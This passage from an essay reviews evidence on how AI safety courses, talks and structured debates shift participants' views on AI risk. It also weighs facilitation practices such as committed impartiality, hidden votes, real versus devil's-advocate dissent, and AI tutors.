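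BlueDot trains thousands of people a year, so it should be able to recruit 800 participants, but finding 100 facilitators for one round would be difficult. A facilitator who leads four cohorts doesn't count as four facilitators, because all four groups hear the same person's opinions. BlueDot could spread the trial over several monthly rounds instead of one, as long as it randomly divided the facilitators within each round. A surprise like November's would then reach cohorts in both halves of the trial at the same time.

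## Measured changes of view in AI safety cohorts and comparable discussions

No AI safety course appears to have run a trial like this. The best direct evidence is still a survey from the end of the summer 2021 programme, in which the organisers asked participants how their perception of AI risk had changed. Of those who answered, 42% had become more concerned, 5% less concerned, 49% reported no change and 4% were unsure.

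People who became more concerned therefore outnumbered people who became less concerned by about nine to one. But only 83 of the 168 participants responded, so the ratio among all participants could be very different.

| Answer | Respondents (approximate) | Possible share of all 168 participants |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 35 (42%) | 21% to 71% |
| No change | 41 (49%) | 24% to 75% |
| Less concerned | 4 (5%) | 2% to 53% |
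| Unsure | 3 (4%) | 2% to 52% |

The low end of each range is the figure if none of the 85 non-respondents would have given that answer, and the high end is the figure if all of them would have. The extremes are unlikely. About 120 participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, so at least 37 regular attenders didn't respond. If 37 of the non-respondents would have answered in the same proportions as the respondents, and the other 48 hadn't become more concerned, the true figure would be about 30%.

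### What participants remembered

The survey also relied on participants' memory of their views before the course, which they had to compare with their current views. Someone who enjoyed seven weeks of discussion may expect their view to have changed, and so remember being less worried at the start than they were.

At the end of the programme, the organisers also asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before it started. The average rose by 10%, though it isn't clear whether this means, for example, from 30% to 40% or from 30% to 33%.

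They had good reason not to use the application forms as a baseline, since applicants may inflate their answers to improve their chances of getting in. An applicant who thinks there is a 40% chance that they will work in AI safety might write 60%. If the course then raised their real estimate to 50%, a comparison with the form would show a fall of ten points. The private ratings in the proposed trial would avoid both problems.

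People who became more concerned mostly gave reasons related to the subject. They understood more of the ways AI could cause harm, saw few concrete paths to safety, or realised how few people were working on the problem. Those who became less concerned felt they understood the subject better, but also appreciated how much researchers disagreed. These answers fit learning better than social pressure, but Asch's interviews showed that people's own explanations can't rule out pressure.

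Some comments, which the organisers picked to show a range of views, describe changes on narrower questions. One participant said they would probably not have taken AI safety seriously without the course, and came to prefer OpenAI's style of safety research to that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a more theoretical and pessimistic group. Another concluded that the AI safety community was too insular, and a third became more certain that a career in the field wasn't right for them. A course can evidently leave people more critical of the field as well as more worried about AI.

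The organisers didn't break any of these results down by facilitator. The 83 responses came from 33 cohorts, an average of two or three each, which is too few to tell whether one facilitator's group changed their views differently from another's.

### What later courses measured

Later courses have published a good deal about attendance, satisfaction and careers, but apparently nothing comparable about beliefs.

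| Course | Survey responses | What the organisers published | Change in beliefs about AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge, summer 2021 | 83 of 168 | Attendance, ratings, career plans | One question, from memory |
| BlueDot, 2022 | Alumni survey in 2024 | Careers | None |
| BlueDot, June 2024 | End-of-course feedback | Attendance, ratings, projects | None |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | About 18 of 63 | Attendance, ratings, career interest | None |
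| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | About 8 of 60 | Attendance, ratings, career interest | None |

The most ambitious of these evaluations followed the careers of 342 people to whom BlueDot had offered places on its 2022 alignment course. 18 were working on AI safety when they were accepted, compared with 123 about two years later. BlueDot found that 85 of the additional 105 had already wanted to work in the field, and thinks the course helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had shown no such interest in their applications, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course.

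BlueDot estimates that about four-fifths of the new entrants already had the ambition when they arrived, which is a useful measure of self-selection. The course's effect on the remaining fifth is less certain, because the evaluation had no comparison group and ChatGPT came out during those two years. Some people with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 would surely have developed one anyway. Taking a job is also little evidence of whether someone changed their mind, or on which cruxes.

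By 2024, BlueDot was tracking its courses more closely. In its review of the June 2024 course, BlueDot reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session, 50% submitted a project, and the readings for all but one session had an average rating above four. It also used interviews, projects and conversations with facilitators to judge how well the course had motivated people. One common failure, in its view, was "participants failing to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks".

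BlueDot wanted the course to change how participants saw the danger, but it published no figures on how often that happened. It also doesn't distinguish between participants who misunderstood the argument, and so need a clearer explanation, and those who understood it but weren't convinced. Participants in the second group may have learned what a course ought to teach.

Some facilitators had also told BlueDot that the course might not focus clearly enough on catastrophic risks. BlueDot agreed and planned to change the second session. Facilitators' feedback can therefore affect later cohorts too.

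Smaller programmes have less data. AIS Collab Germany, which runs introductory discussion groups, reports that about a quarter of participants in each of two rounds were interested in a long-term career in AI safety. In the summer 2024 round, that was about two of roughly eight respondents. Attendance had fallen from 90% to 40% in the first round, so the respondents were probably among the keenest participants.

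They rated the sense of community about 9 out of 10 in both rounds, but their willingness to recommend the course only 7 or 8. If that pattern held in a larger sample, it would matter for identification, Kelman's term for adopting views that go with a valued relationship or role, because people can feel they belong to a group before deciding whether its arguments are right.

Courses can get more students to respond. At Harvard, 44 of 65 students responded to the evaluation of an AI alignment course (2025) taught by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Students in an ordinary university course are used to filling in evaluations, but a cohort could get some of the same benefit by setting aside five minutes of the last meeting for one.

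### Before and after a public talk

The closest example of a proper before-and-after measurement of views on AI risk comes from a single evening. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book at the centre of Lens Academy's course. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, before the audience asked questions.

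Audience members answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the event. One was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. A third of those 89 raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest didn't change it.

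| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one.

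Persuasive arguments theory would predict the pattern by familiarity, since people who already know the arguments hear little that is new. The pattern would also appear if newcomers deferred more to a confident speaker. The groups had started with similar estimates, so having more room to rise doesn't explain why newcomers moved further. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk might have been more inclined to say they had known only a little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

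Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between larger estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a persuasive speaker can raise both without giving the audience a fair sample of the evidence. AI researchers in a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question, which did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Many people in this audience started far above that figure and ended even further above it.

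The study had no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and nobody measured whether the change lasted. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. Still, 33% became more worried after an hour, not far below the 42% who said the same after seven weeks in 2021. The questions and audiences were too different for a close comparison, but much of a course's effect on concern could come early, before cohort members have had much time to influence one another.

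### Sceptics who read the arguments and stayed sceptical

People with considered views changed them much less, even with far more time. The 20% and 0.12% estimates of existential catastrophe given earlier come from the end of a study that Rosenberg and colleagues ran at the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future.

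The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series, which argues that AI could transform the world within decades. Participants then debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, about three times as long as AGI Strategy takes, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

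| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The sceptics' views barely changed, and whether they became slightly more or less worried depends on which average one uses. Five raised their estimates, not counting corrections of typing errors, and four lowered them. In the other group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments. Only one cited a better understanding of an argument about the risk, which concerned how often other species have died out since humans arose.

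Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of agreement, since each side could afterwards state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The two sides were also closer on other questions. Both thought that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median worried participant). The sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI doing severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. A course that measured only the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would miss agreement of this kind, as well as any changes of mind on these other questions.

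An earlier, larger project by the same institute had a similar result. In a tournament from June to October 2022, specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong.

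Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI expected other people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were. A facilitator who made the same mistake could unintentionally give a cohort an exaggerated impression of how worried the experts are.

### Why newcomers may respond differently

Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who were especially unlikely to change their minds. Their sceptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. Anyone the tournament had persuaded to worry would not have qualified. The two projects therefore don't show that discussion in general fails to change minds about AI risk, or that a cohort can't do much harm or good.

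The setting also protected them from most kinds of social influence. The two sides were equal in number and spoke mainly one to one, and moderators joined most of the calls to draw out the disagreement. The researchers paid participants by the hour. By contrast, a newcomer in a cohort may have no settled view, face several people who are already worried, and hope that the facilitator will introduce them to an employer.

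The projects show that careful people can spend weeks on the case for AI risk, understand it and remain unconvinced. If newcomers change their views much more in 25 hours, the quality of the arguments is probably not the only reason. Newcomers may be more open-minded than forecasters with a position to defend. They may also be less able to spot a weak step in an argument, or more willing to trust the facilitator.

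Peers can matter even to experts. When Rosenberg and colleagues looked for future events that would change participants' estimates, one of the most informative for both groups was whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mostly informational influence, because a change of mind by someone you trust suggests they have learned something important. But they couldn't separate it from normative influence and left that for later work.

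Views also change slowly outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had collaborated with people they disagreed with. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which a single before-and-after number wouldn't show.

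### A five-minute reading for experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested the effect of reading without discussion on people who work in AI. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.) The 111 respondents rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four short passages, assigned at random. In three of the passages, Stuart Russell explained the alignment problem, Leopold Aschenbrenner described a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress, and Bill Joy warned mainly about technologies other than AI. The fourth, a *WIRED* news article that didn't mention existential risk, served as a baseline.

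Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change could have been due to chance. The different passages had similar effects. Field suggests that people's worldviews about AI are hard to change.

The experiment was too small to support much of that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage if they were evenly split. Under the conventions used for the cohort trial, a comparison between the first three passages and the baseline could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 of a point or more on the five-point scale. Using the earlier ratings might reduce that to 0.6. Five minutes of reading would be very unlikely to move a machine learning researcher that far. About 90% of the people Field contacted didn't respond at all, and those who did may have had firmer opinions than the rest.

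Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field thinks that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, though the sceptics in Rosenberg's study stayed sceptical after learning the arguments. The link could just as well run the other way, because people who find the risk implausible have little reason to learn the vocabulary.

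### A reading, a discussion and lunch

The best controlled evidence from a setting like a cohort meeting concerns vegetarianism. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. In one week of the course, about half the students read a ten-page article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, and could also watch a video. They then discussed the topic for 50 minutes in a section of up to 25 people, led by a graduate teaching assistant. The other students did the same with charitable giving as the topic.

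About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained campus dining receipts for 495 students. Before the class, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 included meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

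Self-selection is a much smaller problem here than in an AI safety course, because these students had signed up for philosophy, not for a week on vegetarianism. In the spring term, the researchers raised enrolment limits slowly to spread students almost at random between paired sections, but they couldn't do this in the autumn. The receipts also seem to reflect acceptance more than compliance, since no teaching assistant was watching when students bought lunch. Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change in purchases, while Cokelet and Singer, a famous advocate of vegetarianism, had expected one.

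The article was one-sided, as many cohort readings are, though the teaching assistants presented both sides. The researchers point out that this is common in philosophy teaching, especially when most students are likely to oppose the article's conclusion. They chose the subject partly because philosophers who write about it widely agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat. If so, students who moved in that direction moved towards informed opinion. A shift in cohort participants' estimates of catastrophe can't be described that way, because informed opinion on catastrophe is so divided.

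We can't tell from the 2020 study whether the effect depended on who led the discussion, which would be especially useful to know for cohorts. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who led sections on meat were vegetarians. Some told their students so and others didn't, but Schwitzgebel and colleagues didn't include this or differences in teaching style in their analysis. The 14-point difference in opinion is therefore the combined effect of an article, a discussion, an optional video and a leader who lived by the article's conclusion.

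The researchers disagree about which of these mattered most. Scientific American reports that Schwitzgebel suspects social influence, since classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned being vegetarian and made it seem achievable or more common. He ranked the video second and rational argument last, while Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a bigger role. Nina Strohminger, a psychologist who commented on the study, couldn't rule out an unknown difference between the groups and said another nudge might reverse the effect.

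To try to separate the causes, the team then had 730 students in three philosophy classes read the same article and discuss it in small groups, but showed the video to only half of them (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 2023). A similar comparison of section leaders would need some who eat meat and some who don't, all teaching the same article. The cohort trial would likewise need some sceptical facilitators, and people like the sceptics in Rosenberg's study would be good candidates.

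## Facilitation practices meant to protect independent judgement

Courses can try to protect participants' judgement without waiting for such a trial. Several inexpensive practices might help, most borrowed from schools, citizens' assemblies and experiments on small groups. Nobody appears to have tested them in AI safety cohorts, so the case for each depends on how it works elsewhere.

### Whether to state a view

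Schoolteachers have long disagreed about whether to share their own views with students. In *Discussing Controversial Issues*, Kelly (1986) described four stances a teacher can take and preferred committed impartiality.

| Stance | What the teacher does | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive neutrality | Keeps controversial questions out of the classroom | Can't sway students on questions the class never discusses | Students get no practice in handling disagreement |
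| Exclusive partiality | Teaches one side as correct | May counter a bias that students already have | Students may never hear a good opposing argument |
| Neutral impartiality | Gives every side a fair hearing and keeps quiet about their own view | Students have to reach their own conclusions | The teacher's view may slip out disguised as fact |
| Committed impartiality | Gives every side a fair hearing and also states their own view | Students can allow for the teacher's bias | Students may adopt the view to please the teacher |

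A course on AI risk can hardly avoid controversy. But a facilitator who rushes past the question of whether AI poses much risk, and spends the session on technical methods, comes close to excluding the most important disagreement from discussion, an approach known as exclusive neutrality.

Newcomers to an AI safety course may have heard all their lives that technology turns out fine, but that vague reassurance isn't the best case for the view. This weakens the usual argument for exclusive partiality, which is that society has already taught students the other side.

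Most of the debate is about the other two stances. Journell (2016), in *Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure*, argues for committed impartiality because teachers who try to hide their opinions usually fail. During the 2012 presidential election, Journell observed a civics teacher who kept quiet about planning to vote for Obama but regularly showed a preference for Obama's policies. Afterwards, 11 of 26 students worked out the teacher's choice from things said in class. Another eight guessed correctly but couldn't point to anything the teacher had said, four guessed Romney and three had no idea. So more than half the class heard the remarks without clearly recognising them as one side's opinions.

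In 2008, Journell also surveyed the classes of two teachers who openly supported a candidate. Neither class moved towards its teacher's politics. One of the teachers regularly called Republicans names such as "narrow-minded" and "evil", and a conservative student said this had made him "more of a Republican".

Two classes provide very little evidence. Many American teenagers also already support a political party, while newcomers to AI safety are rarely as committed to a date for transformative AI. The Yale moderators did shift votes by openly favouring an option, on a question where few students had strong commitments either.

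*Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* (McAvoy, 2017) distinguishes sharing a view as one among many from advocating it. In a study by McAvoy and Diana Hess, 79% of 518 high school students thought it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions, but the students who liked this felt strongly that teachers shouldn't push their views.

McAvoy and Hess call unintended disclosure "political seepage". In McAvoy's example, an economics teacher remarks that all the indicators improved under Obama and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they're talking about. A facilitator could make a similar remark about the pace of AI progress. McAvoy cites research in which teachers who made such remarks typically didn't remember them and believed they kept their views to themselves. A facilitator's claim to have stayed neutral is therefore weak evidence that they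 did.

In *Social Studies Teachers' Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* (Miller-Lane, Denton and May, 2006), nine of the 12 teachers interviewed in a rural American county rejected Kelly's advice to disclose their views, because they feared a backlash from the community. That reason hardly applies to facilitators of adults on a video call, who have much less to fear from parents.

### What facilitators learn to do

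Effective altruism organisations have published detailed advice for their discussion group facilitators. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What's the point of the Introduction to Effective Altruism Program?* tells facilitators that their goal is "not to teach the content" but to help participants discuss it.

*Running Program Sessions*, a guide to a similar introductory programme, recommends an approach close to committed impartiality. It says facilitators may present arguments but should make clear whether they are explaining a core idea, describing what some people believe, playing devil's advocate or giving a personal opinion. If everyone agrees, they can ask for reasons the group might be wrong. In a week on animal welfare, they should repeat that the programme doesn't aim to convince anyone of a particular moral view.

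The same guide is less open elsewhere. One first-week discussion compares participants to a doctor who has to choose which patients to treat. The guide prints answers beside four of the questions, and the answer to the last of these, on whether participants should prioritise as the doctor did, is "Yes!" In the week on longtermism (the view that the long-term future should be a key moral concern), facilitators ask for the best arguments against it. To prepare, they read a paper that sets out those arguments to rebut them.

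In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *About the In-Depth EA Program*, facilitators get a list of key points to cover each week, with advice not to tell participants what the points are. The stated reason is that participants might otherwise aim for those points instead of following their own interests. This is sensible, but participants who don't know where a discussion is meant to go can't easily object to its direction.

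Jessica McCurdy, who trained about 100 facilitators for these programmes, suggests in *Group Discussion Facilitator Training Guide* (2021) explicitly asking whether anyone disagrees when a group seems unanimous. In an optional session, trainees practised replying to a shared list of questions, misconceptions and criticisms. Listing criticisms with misconceptions could teach facilitators to treat both as things to clear up. *Facilitation tips*, which reprints McCurdy's advice, also recommends moving to "safe ground" if a conversation might be becoming controversial. That protects people from getting upset, but it could also end the discussion a cohort most needs to have.

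BlueDot redesigned its facilitator training in 2023 with two academics, Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel. *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills* describes a version the two later ran for community organisers. It taught a cycle of asking a question, pausing, picking someone to answer, listening, elaborating on the answer and summarising. The last two steps give a facilitator the most room to influence a group, because an elaboration can improve some people's points more than others'. The organisers' confidence in their own facilitation rose by half a point on a five-point scale, but only seven people completed the final survey, and it didn't cover whether the people they led thought more independently.

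Facilitation is stricter in citizens' assemblies. In Walker-Dawson's *Q&A*, Dom Ward, a facilitator for the British organisation Involve, explains that a facilitator looks after the discussion but never its content. Ward had to learn not to nod because participants can take it for agreement, and the partisan moderators at Yale could use nods to show agreement. Ward will still step in when someone's behaviour harms others, and calls this being impartial but not neutral.

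An AI safety cohort couldn't adopt this standard unchanged, because its facilitator is usually the only expert on the call. An assembly brings in expert witnesses to answer questions, so its facilitators can avoid commenting on the subject.

### Hidden votes, equal turns and speaking last

In a hidden vote, participants submit their estimates through a form before any discussion, and nobody sees the results until everyone has answered. The group then sees the spread of answers without names. Answering privately only modestly reduced conformity in line-judgement experiments, but participants had usually heard the others' answers first. When Deutsch and Gerard asked some students to write down their own judgement before learning anyone else's, those students went along with the group much less often.

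That result also suggests a drawback of committing to a number, which is that people may cling to it when they hear a good reason to change. Anonymous voting should help because nobody has to defend a number in public, but in a group of eight, members can often guess who gave an unusual answer.

Equal turns stop confident people from taking over, and seemed to help the minority in one of the two Yale discussions. A BlueDot Impact facilitator raises a virtual hand after someone has spoken for a minute or two, and sometimes calls first on people who haven't spoken. But equal turns still give the majority view more time. If seven people are worried and one isn't, the worried side gets seven-eighths of the discussion. A strict time limit can also cut off two people just as they discover what they really disagree about.

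Facilitators can also wait to give their opinion. Residence hall teams whose leaders waited came up with more solutions. Three of the 12 trainee teachers Deirdre Kelly and Gabriella Minnes Brandes interviewed for *Shifting Out of "Neutral"* (2001) thought it best to hold back their view until the end of a discussion, if they gave one at all.

However, having the last word is an advantage, as it was for the partisan moderators at Yale. A facilitator who wants to speak last without using this advantage should wait until participants have privately recorded their final estimates, and leave a few minutes afterwards for people to argue back.

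### Critics, mixed groups and real dissent

Persuasion's *Educators Should Practice Principled Neutrality* recommends the critic Wayne Booth's "rival thinkers" approach, in which teachers assign texts that reject their own position. A course could go further and assign one side's best reading to half of each cohort and the other side's best reading to the rest, since framing effects disappeared in groups that mixed readers of each side. The main drawback is that time is limited, so each critic displaces another reading. A poorly chosen critic could also do harm, since participants who find the only critic on the list unconvincing may conclude that there are no better ones.

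Mixed membership brings in objections that organisers didn't think of, but people who disagree are hard to find. If one applicant in ten is a sceptic and organisers form cohorts of eight at random, 43% of cohorts will have no sceptic and 38% will have exactly one.

Suppose a course divides 80 participants, eight of them sceptics, into ten cohorts. Organisers could put one sceptic in each of eight cohorts, which would let the most people hear a real objection, or two in each of four cohorts, which would leave six cohorts with none. Asch's results with a single ally suggest that a pair might speak much more freely than a lone sceptic whom everyone expects to represent the opposition. Choosing between these arrangements would be hard without data, but a course could try both and compare them.

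When a cohort has no sceptic, a facilitator may ask someone to play one. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that this is a poor substitute for real disagreement. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) compared a devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed. People who faced the real dissenter had more original thoughts, considered the opposite position more and changed their attitudes more. Those who faced the devil's advocate thought of further support for what they already believed, perhaps because they were practising rebuttals to objections that nobody held.

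In an earlier study, nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore added versions in which the group did know, including one in which the advocate agreed with the position they had to argue. They also counted and rated the solutions that groups produced. Groups with an authentic dissenter still did better than groups with any kind of devil's advocate. So a facilitator who assigns the sceptic's role to the cohort's one real sceptic might weaken that person's objections by making them look like part of an exercise.

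Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, is less negative about devil's advocates, describing the evidence as mixed, with some signs that they help. Collins also mentions that Stasser and colleagues (1995) brought out more unshared information by labelling group members as experts. A facilitator could do this by saying at the start that one participant knows about power grids and another about hospital purchasing.

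In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends a more demanding practice. After choosing a stock, staff at one investment firm spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about them. Nemeth thinks serious work of this kind comes close to real dissent. A cohort could ask for one page, though that would still take up a good part of someone's preparation time.

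### A 30-minute exercise on one crux

BlueDot Impact's 2024 voting exercise took half an hour and covered six statements. The version below uses the same amount of time for only the first statement, on whether transformative AI will arrive within 15 years. Participants now give a probability that it will arrive by the end of 2041. Before the meeting, four of the eight participants read a strong case for an early arrival, and the other four read a strong case for a late one. Each case is written by someone who believes it.

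| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Everyone privately enters a probability and the piece of evidence that would change it most |
| 3–5 | The facilitator shows the spread of answers, without names or comment |
| 5–13 | Each participant has one minute to offer a consideration, preferably one from their own work, and nobody replies yet |
| 13–20 | Pairs with different readings work out where they disagree and why |
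| 20–25 | The group discusses the best argument against the majority's view |
| 25–27 | Everyone privately enters a second probability |
| 27–30 | The facilitator gives their own estimate and the best reason to doubt it, and participants reply |

In the discussion at minute 20, the facilitator asks whether anyone holds the minority view and wants to defend it. If nobody does, the facilitator reads aloud a paragraph by a real sceptic. This avoids making a participant play devil's advocate, though the sceptic isn't there to answer questions.

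Throughout, the facilitator can correct factual mistakes and explain terms, but doesn't comment on the estimate. If a participant says that no company has built a particular kind of system when one has, the facilitator can correct this immediately, since there is no benefit in waiting until minute 27.

The exercise has drawbacks. It leaves out five of BlueDot's six statements and gives pairs seven minutes instead of ten. The organisers also have to find two readings of similar quality, and if a participant skips theirs, their partner has nobody to argue with. But the two private votes would give the course a small measurement of how each cohort's views changed before the facilitator gave an opinion.

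### Encouraging scepticism and splitting the role

A facilitator of the Cambridge course who also worked in machine learning replied to the Finnish data scientist's essay. This facilitator had encouraged participants to be sceptical of all the material, and stepped in when their scepticism came from a misunderstanding. They did so because they thought that many of the arguments were speculative or used poorly defined terms, and that the field would fail if its first members' views shaped everyone else's too much. The cohort seemed to respond thoughtfully.

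The data scientist was not fully convinced. A participant who thinks a good student should be sceptical can pretend to be, and a facilitator who hardly knows them can't tell whether the scepticism is real. People may also ask only the questions that sound clever. One of her mathematics professors tried to prevent this by accepting "I did not understand anything" as a valid question. This helped somewhat, but she still often stayed silent.

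She had seen a similar problem when teaching children to program. If they asked whether a program was good, she asked what they thought, and they usually assumed she was withholding the right answer. Participants may react the same way to a facilitator who answers every question with another question, and spend the session guessing the facilitator's view instead of forming their own.

Another proposal was to use two leaders. One would ask questions and move the group on, while the other would argue the effective altruist position, and the first would sometimes cut the second off. The commenter who suggested this had led Bible study groups, badly by their own account, and thought effective altruism discussions were similar because leaders in both encouraged discussion but had a correct answer in mind.

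Having a second leader argue for a position makes it easier for participants to see who is arguing for what, and frees the moderator from defending anything. But only one side gets an advocate, so the discussion could become more one-sided unless the moderator is good at drawing out objections. A second leader would also double what a course pays for facilitation. A cheaper option would be for two facilitators with different views to swap groups for one week.

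### Automated moderators and AI tutors

A program that only runs a speaking queue and a timer can't reveal an opinion to participants. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues tested whether the kind of moderation affects opinions and learning. They randomly assigned 671 people in Finland to discuss drug policy and fuel prices face to face with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on a platform with automated moderation. Each group had about ten members, received briefing materials and could question experts. The researchers predicted that opinions would change equally in all three settings.

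Equal changes across settings would be hard to interpret. If the correlation within groups is 0.1, the formula used for the cohort trial implies that a comparison of two settings could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 standard deviations or more. Every group also had a moderator of some kind, so the experiment can show whether software influences people more than humans do, but not how much either influences them.

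An AI tutor differs because it discusses the content. Lens Academy's *The number of people who deeply understand superintelligence risk* describes a process in which a student reads a section, the tutor asks for an explanation in the student's own words, and the tutor then helps improve it. No other participant is listening, which should reduce the pressure to agree with peers.

But a tutor that tries to improve a student's explanation can end up correcting the student's conclusion. Suppose a student writes that developers would notice during testing if a system had learned the wrong goal. The tutor could point out that the argument concerns systems that behave well during tests, and ask whether the student finds that plausible. Or it could treat the objection as a mistake and keep arguing until the student drops it. The second response is a real possibility because Lens Academy has a firm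 position on the risk, although nothing published shows how often it happens.

A bias in an AI tutor would reach every student, whereas human facilitators' biases differ and may partly cancel out. But the tutor's bias would be much easier to detect, because organisers could give the tutor hundreds of scripted answers, half doubting the case for risk and half doubting the case for optimism, and check whether it challenges both kinds equally hard.

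This is worth checking because AI systems can change people's opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the writers' own opinions leaned towards that side. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had an AI debate conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. That AI was instructed to persuade, and a tutor need not be, but today's systems are far more capable than those in either study.

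### When neutrality misleads

A facilitator who has worked on AI safety for years knows much that participants don't, and strict neutrality can keep that knowledge from them. In EdCan's *Impartiality Without Illusions*, the education professor Bruce Maxwell argues that many publicly controversial questions have well-established answers, and that teachers who present them as open suggest that facts are negotiable and expertise is just opinion. He notes that Canadian courts allow teachers to challenge misinformation and don't require them to treat all views as equally credible.

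Neutrality can also leave an existing imbalance in place. Deirdre Kelly and Minnes Brandes object to treating the classroom as a marketplace where ideas compete on equal terms, because some ideas start with much more power behind them. Their concern is social inequality, but views favoured by a cohort's curriculum have a similar advantage. If the week's readings all support one conclusion, a facilitator who adds nothing does not correct that advantage. An impartial facilitator would have to supply the missing argument, and so would need to know it well.

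Facilitators can still treat settled facts differently from open questions. McAvoy points out that a teacher who corrects a student's denial of the Holocaust is correcting a factual error, not sharing a political view. Similarly, a facilitator can state as fact that AI systems have pursued goals their developers didn't intend, and let participants decide how likely a catastrophe is.

The hard cases lie in between, and people in the field may be too quick to call them settled. A facilitator can check by asking whether informed sceptics accept the claim. In Rosenberg's study, the sceptics and the worried participants both expected very capable AI by 2100, so a facilitator could fairly tell a doubtful participant that this view isn't confined to people who fear AI. The two groups remained far apart on the chance of catastrophe, so a facilitator who gives an estimate of it should also say that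 well-informed people have studied the same arguments and reached a very different one.
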